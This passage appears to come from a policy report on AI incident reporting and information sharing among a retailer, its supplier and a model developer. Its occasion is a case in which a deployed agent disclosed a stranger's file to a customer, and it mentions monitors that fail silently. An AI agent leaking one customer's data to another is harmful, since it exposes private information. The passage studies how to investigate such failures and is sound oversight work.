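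Incident reporting in general depends on the company noticing the problem, so a company whose monitor has failed silently can't report the incidents it missed. It also gives a company that suspects a problem some reason not to look closely. Article 72 is more useful here because it requires the provider to look for problems. Incident reports also go mainly to regulators, so another retailer with the same faulty agent may hear nothing.

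### Sharing more without exposing customers

Srikumar and Nguyen want a common format for recording which model an agent called, which tools it used and what data it accessed. With such a format, explaining the retailer's disclosure of the stranger's file might take an afternoon instead of weeks. They also want the format to limit who can read a record and how long anyone keeps it.

If the retailer shared complete conversations to investigate disclosures, it would increase the risk of further disclosures. If each of the four companies kept a full copy and had a 1% chance of a data breach each year, the chance that at least one of them leaked it would be 3.9% a year.

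Most investigations need much less. If all four companies attach the same request number to their records, the retailer can send that number to its supplier with a question, such as whether the model changed that week. The supplier passes the question to the developer, which looks up the request and answers. No conversation leaves the company that holds it. If the cause is in the wording of the conversation, this method fails, but the companies could share that one conversation with names and addresses removed.

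Companies often claim more secrecy than trade secrets justify. A developer can reasonably refuse to reveal how it trained a model, but a competitor would learn almost nothing from a version number or the date of a change. Workshop participants also noted that some parties have an incentive to withhold information that is useful to society but embarrassing to them. A supplier whose software caused a disclosure has that incentive. SB 53 offers a reasonable compromise for published safety documents. A developer may remove trade secrets, but must describe and justify what it removed and keep the full version for five years. A retailer could write a similar term into its supplier's contract, so that the complete record still exists if a court or an independent investigator needs it.
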